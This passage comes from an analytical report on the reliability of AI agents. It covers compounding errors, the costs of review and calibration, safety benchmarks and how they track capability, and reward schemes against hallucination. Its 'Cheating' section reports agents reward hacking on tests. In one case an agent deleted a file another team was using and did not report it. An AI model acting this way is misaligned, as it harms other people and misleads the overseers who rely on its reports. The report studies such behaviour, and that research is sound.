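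Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, which matters more for unsupervised work. METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the higher horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% ones, but we can't work out their current lengths from that alone. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Fitting METR's type of curve to 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% gives 44 seconds. We can't have much confidence in either number, since both come from extending a curve far beyond the data.

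### Repaired and repeated errors

The compounding formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right. The run it has a 50% chance of completing grows from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Check-and-retry software works this way.

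How large *c* can be depends on the work. A coding agent can run tests and see that they fail, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may get no sign of the mistake, and may be unable to recover the money even if it finds out. Kwa and colleagues found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but still seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information.

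Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the record was long but correct, but not when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. For the other models, deleting earlier answers from the record helped, but telling them to check themselves did not fully solve the problem.

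This effect cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters when the agent could otherwise have recovered. An agent that makes a small, easily repaired mistake at step 20 and then becomes more error-prone may have a much worse problem by step 100.

Mistakes that come in bunches can be better for an agent's owner than the same number scattered, because more runs finish without any. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but always ten in a row, because it misreads an instruction and then acts on the misreading. A new bunch starts about once in a thousand steps, so a run of 69 steps succeeds about 93% of the time, compared with about 50% if each mistake were independent. The share of wrong steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised.

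Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. In February 2026 Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that horizon curves cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

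Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, two runs both succeeded more often than a constant risk predicts, which suggests that the risk rises. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

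Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The result could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. If the risk of a mistake does rise within a task, owners could reduce mistakes by splitting a long job into short ones that each start afresh. Splitting the job would make no difference if the risk were constant, unless someone checked the work in between.

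The compounding model is a reasonable first approximation, and it is probably right about the main point, that small changes in the rate of unrepaired errors can greatly change how long an agent can work alone. It is much less useful for predicting exactly how long, especially at 99%.

### The cost of review

How reliable does an agent have to be before its owner stops checking? Suppose it completes a task correctly with probability *p*, an error that nobody notices costs *L*, and a check that finds every error costs *R*. Without checks, the owner loses (1 − *p*)*L* per task on average. Unsupervised work is therefore cheaper when

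(1 − *p*)*L* < *R*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *R*/*L*.

If an agent pays invoices, and an unnoticed error costs $500 while a check costs $10, then checking every task saves money only when the agent's accuracy is below 98%. At 95% accuracy, errors in unchecked work cost an average of $25 per task, so the owner should check every task. At 99% they cost $5, which is less than the price of a check.

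The accuracy an agent needs to work unchecked depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a check. If a check costs $10, the agent needs 80% accuracy when an error costs $50 and 99.9% when an error costs $10,000. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy corresponds to errors that cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a check. Agents can therefore work alone on low-stakes tasks long before they can on dangerous ones.

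Together, the two models imply that an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and must succeed on 98% of its invoices can take about 20 steps per invoice. The same agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error. Measuring it at 50% success therefore overstates the number of steps it can take per invoice by a factor of about 34.

At 98% accuracy, checking every task and checking none both cost $10 a task. Above that, the owner does better to stop checking altogether, but the savings grow gradually, and even a perfect agent would save only the $10 check. The third premise of the argument for covering reliability research, that unsupervised agents are worth much more than checked ones, therefore depends on how large the cost of checking is compared with everything else. If running the agent costs $1 a task, then at 99.9% accuracy the total is $11 with a check and $1.50 without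 one. The owner pays about a seventh as much, and tasks worth only $5 to the owner become worth doing for the first time.

Several complications move the line:

- **Damage limits.** If the owner caps what the agent can pay out, so that an error costs $100 instead of $500, the line falls to 90%. An agent with 95% accuracy can then work unsupervised although it makes exactly as many mistakes as before.
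- **Rare disasters.** If one error in 10,000 costs an extra $5 million, the average error costs another $500, and the line rises from 98% to 99%.
- **Imperfect checks.** If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, checking is worth less and the line falls to 97.5%.
- **Costs to other people.** If customers bear half of the cost of each error, the owner's line falls to 96%, while the line for society as a whole stays at 98%.

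Imperfect checks also affect measurements of agents. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. An owner relying on the same automatic scoring would have overestimated *p*. Even owners who have measured *p* correctly may stop checking too early if they do not bear all the harm from mistakes. More reliable agents would reduce this problem but not remove it.

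### Calibration without extra accuracy

So far the owner has had to check either everything or nothing. An agent with useful confidence scores makes it possible to check only the doubtful tasks. If the agent flags a share *f* of its tasks, and the flagged tasks contain a share *h* of all its errors, the average cost per task is

*fR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L*.

Suppose the invoice agent is right 95% of the time, and that it flags the 10% of its invoices that contain 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 invoices, it gets 50 wrong. It flags 100 invoices, which contain 40 of the errors, and checking them costs $1,000. The other 900 contain 10 errors, which cost $5,000. The total is $6,000, or $6 an invoice, compared with $10 for checking everything and $25 for checking nothing.

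The agent is no more accurate than before, but the invoices it didn't flag are now 98.9% correct. That is above the 98% line, so the owner can leave them unchecked. The flagged ones are only 60% correct. To reach the same $6 with no checks, developers would have to raise the agent's accuracy from 95% to 98.8%, eliminating about three-quarters of its errors.

If the agent still flags 10% of its invoices, those invoices must contain at least 64% of the errors for checking only them to be cheaper than checking everything. Flagging at random costs $23.50, so the gain comes from flagging the invoices more likely to be wrong, an ability Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. If the agent's estimates are also calibrated, the owner can use them to set the limit, checking each invoice whose chance of being wrong is above *R*/*L*, which is 2% here.

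Abstention works the same way, except that a person does the flagged task instead of checking it. If a person charges $40 to do an invoice, the average cost across all invoices is $9, still less than checking everything. Above $50, abstention is no longer cheaper, so an agent that abstains may save its owner nothing if the work it hands back is expensive.

This is the clearest theoretical example of a deployment-enabling gain. With the scores, nine out of ten invoices no longer need a person to check them, yet the scores, unlike a cut in the error rate, need not raise the agent's 50% time horizon. Because a person still checks the tenth invoice, this arrangement is safer than one in which the owner checks nothing and accepts a 5% error rate.

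Automatic checks could replace even the human reviewer. Suppose a second AI system checks every invoice for $0.50, finds 80% of the errors and corrects them at no further cost. The average cost is then $5.50, lower than in any arrangement with a human reviewer. This saving depends heavily on the two systems making different mistakes. If both misread the same unusual invoice, the check will miss the error, and the 80% detection rate estimated from ordinary invoices will be too high.

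### Weak links and scarce reviewers

The compounding formula has a well-known counterpart in economics. Michael Kremer's "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models a product that requires many tasks. The product's expected value depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the value of everyone else's work.

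This makes an agent's reliability most valuable to companies whose other work is already reliable. Suppose a company must complete ten tasks correctly to make a product worth $10,000. People do nine of them with 99% reliability, and an agent does the tenth with 90%. Raising the agent to 99% adds about $820 to the product's expected value. If the people were only 90% reliable, the same improvement would add about $350. Careful companies, such as aircraft manufacturers, should therefore gain the most from dependable agents, even though they should be the last to adopt erratic ones.

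Kremer also assumed that several mediocre workers cannot do the job of one excellent worker. For AI agents, this depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. If the owner can check results easily and perfectly, they can run an agent with 90% accuracy up to three times and keep a result that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will be right 99.9% of the time. Without such a check, the owner can only choose between the three answers by majority vote. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting increased the length of run only marginally. Dedicated reliability research is therefore most needed for work that is hard to check.

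*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, applies Kremer's model to automation. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Whether automating one task is profitable therefore depends on which others the company has automated, and a company may automate several at once even though the machines have improved gradually. Small gains in reliability could then have no visible effect for years, and later a large effect.

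*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, centres on verification. It contrasts the cost of automating work, which falls quickly, with the cost of verifying it, which stays high because it takes human time. In the invoice example, the $10 check does not become cheaper as the agent does. It may even become more expensive if companies want the same number of experts to check more and more AI work. That would lower the accuracy at which they would stop checking.

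A shortage of reviewers also makes reliability research much more valuable than the saving per task suggests. Suppose a company has one person who can check 40 invoices a day. If that person has to check everything, the agent can process only 40 a day. If flags mark the right 10% for checking, the same person can supervise 400. The flags save $4 per invoice compared with checking everything, and if the company has enough invoices waiting, they also let it process ten times as many.

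## Whether benchmarked reliability rises with general capability

In the invoice examples, a developer could improve a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its confidence scores separately. In real models they may improve together. If models become more reliable by becoming more capable, restricting reliability research would achieve little, because capability research would bring the same gains wherever it stayed legal. If reliability lags behind capability, improving it takes direct work, and restricting that work would make a difference if it would otherwise have succeeded.

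### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They first needed a single number for capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and put the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights on the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. The capability score of model *i* is

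(*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark below.

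| Property | Benchmark or metric | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and instruction-following | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE, questions with typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
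| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |

(The two calibration rows show the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of with the capability score.)

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its scores correlate with general capability more strongly than two capability benchmarks correlate with each other on average, so a developer could expect to raise the score just by training a larger model. But Ren and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, which tests whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether it admits that it doesn't know.

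The robustness results depend on the type of attack. The questions in AdvGLUE are altered versions of an older set whose scores already had a 61.7% correlation with general capability. The alterations therefore hardly changed what the benchmark measured. More capable models were, however, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

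Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, got clearly worse as the models became more capable, so scaling them further probably would not have fixed it.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the properties these benchmarks measure to scaling and work on the ones that scaling will not fix. This distinction can also help someone drafting a ban. In 2024, a ban on research into TruthfulQA scores would have changed little, because the scores tracked capability, but a ban that covered sycophancy research could have left that problem unsolved. The models tested are now far behind the frontier, so the individual numbers are mainly of historical interest.

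### Two calibration metrics with opposite results

The calibration rows differ by 75 percentage points although both metrics are in common use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what happened, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If *a*(*c*) is the model's accuracy on the answers to which it gives confidence *c*, the score has two parts:

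Brier score = average of (*a*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))

The first part measures miscalibration, and its square root is the calibration error in the table. The second part, called refinement, shrinks when nearly all the model's answers are correct or when its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for both, but their total scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. A developer who went from the first model to the second could advertise a fivefold improvement in a "calibration metric" without having improved calibration.

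Ren and colleagues found the same split in image classifiers, where the correlation with accuracy was 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for calibration error. They accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy changes little, but across models it mostly measures accuracy.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

All these tests used models that answer questions or classify images. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents instead, and split their four parts of reliability into 12 measures.

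| Part | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether they take the actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
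| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Rephrasing | Accuracy when the instructions are worded differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
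| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How little damage the agent does when it breaks one |

All the measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The formula for rephrasing is

min(accuracy on rephrased tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when the tasks are reworded scores 0.85. An agent that gets 20% right under both wordings scores 1, because the measure doesn't reflect the agent's original accuracy.

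For calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence. If group *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* tasks, the score is

1 − Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|.

Suppose an agent does 60 tasks with 90% confidence and gets 70% right, and 40 tasks with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average gap is 16 points, so the score is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84.

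The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Its predictability component is just the Brier score, so a third of the total comes from a metric that tends to improve with accuracy.

The final version of the study, published at the ICML conference in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

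Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

### How far reliability followed accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. They attribute this difference to the range of actions available to the agent, which is narrow in τ-bench's airline booking system and much wider on the open web used in GAIA, where more can go wrong.

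The Princeton team's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the latest scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although all the newest models were noticeably more accurate.

Yet the rank correlation between the 15 agents' accuracy and their overall reliability is 88%. The gains in reliability can still be small, since a rank correlation shows whether two things rise together and not how much. The most accurate agent scores 0.16 higher on overall reliability than the least accurate one. Nearly four-fifths of that difference comes from the Brier score, while consistency and robustness each improve by only 0.05 on their own scales. Without the Brier score, the correlation falls to about 65%.

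Robustness had little room to improve, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. Consistency had plenty of room but rose only from 0.72 to 0.77, so the claim that reliability lags rests more on consistency than on robustness.

The separate measures differ widely in how they correlate with accuracy. The correlations below are calculated from Princeton's leaderboard. With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 50% could easily be due to chance.

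| Measure | Range of scores | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 85% |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 84% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 57% |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 42% |
| Rephrasing | 0.76–0.96 | 15% |
| Action mix | 0.77–0.90 | 7% |

The result for calibration seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 20.1% for calibration error. Overconfidence is probably part of the explanation. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its calibration would improve as it got more tasks right. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 80.0% and a calibration score of 0.80, no better than it would have got by always claiming 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on τ-bench.

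Accuracy does not fully explain calibration. The best-calibrated agent, with a score of 0.93, is fourth in accuracy. Claude models were generally the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA.

An owner who wants to check only the doubtful tasks relies on the agent's discrimination. This is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, tied for the lowest on the leaderboard. In the earlier invoice example, the agent flagged 10% of its invoices and caught 80% of its errors, which corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.87 if ties count as half. The best of the 15 agents reached 0.75, so by this measure none of them could yet support the savings in that example.

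Discrimination has generally improved over time on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. Most agents on τ-bench started with almost no discrimination, though, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy there even modestly by skipping the tasks they were least sure of.

An agent can be consistently wrong, so outcome consistency does not simply rise with accuracy. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest consistency score, 0.80, while an agent with about 50% accuracy has the lowest, 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

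Agents with very high accuracy must also be consistent. An agent with 80% accuracy could in theory have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but the minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point when they answer the objection that reliability is redundant once a model is capable enough. They reply that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks. The implications for a ban depend on the job, because capability research may eventually make agents dependable at booking flights without any dedicated reliability work, while they remain erratic at the hardest jobs they attempt.

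### How much weight the agent results can bear

Errors in a benchmark can make agents look less reliable than they are. An earlier audit found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If an agent solves a task, says it is confident and is then marked wrong, it appears overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks, and measured predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. But 26 tasks is a small sample of customer service, and an even smaller sample of all the work that agents do.

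The team has also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so the early version of the study understated consistency. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 for that task, while the corrected formula gives 0.36.

Princeton found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA: a file contained them, some websites had copies of the benchmark, and, less directly, file paths revealed the benchmark's name. The team blocked all three. The finding of slow progress still held, which makes it more credible.

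Two other choices limit how far the results generalise. On each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), and another could give different reliability scores. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where possible. They warn that this may overestimate the consistency of agents run at a higher temperature for better accuracy.

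Newer models may also have changed the picture. The 15 models predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which came out in November 2026.

### Cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes more recent models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Reward hacking is a failure to follow instructions, and it is especially troublesome in unsupervised work because the result can look like a success.

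Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent met the literal goal but finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
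|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheated least, which fits the idea that capability brings reliability. But differences within companies fit it less well. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any of the open-weight models. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

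The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Faisal says Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. A company might therefore prefer one model for an agent that reads customers' emails and another for an agent that manages its files.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used an automated monitor to search the records of models taking cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. All the models sometimes tried to cheat, and the institute found no clear trend between cheating and capability. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour.

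The evidence for this conclusion is thin because it covers only five models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives their rates, which run from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models and their rates are similar, so there could easily be a trend that would appear only across a wider range of models. AISI also describes its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts.

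Cheating can distort the capability scores too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some individual scores up to fivefold. If scores include passes gained by cheating, a model that often cheats looks more capable and less reliable than one with the same ability that doesn't cheat. A study of many such models could then find that reliability lags behind capability only because of how the tasks were scored.

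### What correlations can't show about cause

Reliability can correlate highly with capability without resulting from it. Developers usually give a new model more computing power, better data, and more training in honesty and rule-following than its predecessor. If they make all these changes together, reliability will rise with capability even if only the training in honesty and rule-following affects reliability.

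Rabanser and colleagues suspect from the progress in calibration and safety that developers trained for it deliberately, but they cannot confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, the 85% correlation for calibration is partly a result of reliability research. Banning that research would then have prevented some of the gain, though a regulator who saw only the correlation would have concluded that the ban made no difference.

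Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have had no post-training, help to separate these explanations. Among base models, capability still had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA and −65.6% with sycophancy. Post-training cannot have caused either pattern, although differences in training data could have. Calibration error, however, was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which suggests that post-training can improve or worsen calibration largely independently of capability.

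Greater reliability could also raise measured capability, as it does with time horizons. GAIA tasks have several steps, so an agent that repairs more of its mistakes will get a higher accuracy score. The correlation would then be high because the two scores partly measure the same thing.

Low correlations are just as hard to interpret. Consistency and discrimination have improved little, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest may be because developers have not concentrated on them or because they are difficult to improve. A restriction would prevent a lot of progress in the first case and much less in the second. Measuring more models would not tell us which is true, because we would need to see what happens when a developer tries to improve them.

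The 15 agents also provide less independent evidence than 15 unrelated agents would, because they run on models from just three companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. If Anthropic has a good method for teaching calibration, it could affect all of the company's recent models, but the correlation would count each model as a separate case.

Keeping the model fixed and changing one thing avoids most of these problems. Kouremetis tested the same 22 models with different instructions. Telling them in detail which behaviour was prohibited, and that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts. Capability cannot explain the drop, because the models did not change. Experiments that change a single model's training can similarly test whether reliability research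 itself improves reliability.

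## Training experiments on hallucination and calibration

Training a model to hallucinate less can have three effects. The model may be right more often when it answers, it may solve harder problems, and its owner may be able to check less of its work. Only the second is a gain in capability. Experiments on a single model can often separate these effects, but nearly all such experiments use short questions with known answers, so there is much less evidence about agents.

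### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

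Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so a model cannot reliably get them right unless it has learned each one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so developers could in principle fix the problem in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, a software repair test that gives zero for both an incorrect fix and an honest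 report of failure.

They propose writing a confidence target *t* into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

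Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong on average. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Under ordinary grading, guessing scores 69 points and declining scores 57. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing scores −24 and declining scores 48. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but it is right on 69% of the questions it attempts when it guesses and 95% when it declines the doubtful ones.

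The target can match the stakes. The owner in the earlier example, who needs 98% accuracy before leaving invoices unchecked, would set a penalty of 49 points.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence target because it is impossible to say which model is best when the penalty for wrong answers is hidden. A model that answers more often scores higher if the penalty is small, and one that abstains more often scores higher if it is large. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust to it, and one model may then be best at every level. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration. Testers can measure it by comparing error rates at different targets, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

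### Changing the instructions without retraining

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of this work published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results without and with this self-check. The error rates are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

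| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

The self-check made every model more accurate on the questions it attempted, although none had learned anything. It also discarded some right answers, so all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by plain accuracy. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the self-check improved every model's score at every penalty.

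The same experiment shows that testers can easily mistake caution for ignorance. When the instructions told the models always to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose only from 49% to 50%. The gap between them shrank from 12 points to 4, although neither model had changed. Testers who want to know whether training has changed what a model can do therefore have to make it answer every question.

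When the model had to guess, it could use the self-check only to choose the better of the two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, so a method for catching errors also slightly improved capability.

Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models reliable. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the self-check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. The team ran these tests in February 2026, and newer models may do better.

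A comparison of two small OpenAI models separates knowledge from caution more clearly. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. It was right on 43% of the questions it attempted, compared with 21% for o4-mini. But when both had to guess, they got 21.8% and 20.2% right, so almost the whole reduction in errors came from declining.

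Most of the questions GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have answered incorrectly. When it had to answer nearly all of the questions it had previously declined, its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, which suggests that about 9% of those guesses were right. But more than half of the answers it gave when it was allowed to decline were wrong, so it would still need supervision on questions this hard.

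### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The usual reward for teaching models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence *q* after each answer and subtracted a Brier score from the usual reward:

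reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence scores only −0.01.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

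The reward has to include correctness because a model rewarded for calibration alone, as in some earlier methods, could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, such an answer earns 0, which is less than the average reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success. The choice of calibration score also matters, because a logarithmic score has no limit on how severely it punishes overconfidence. With that score, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

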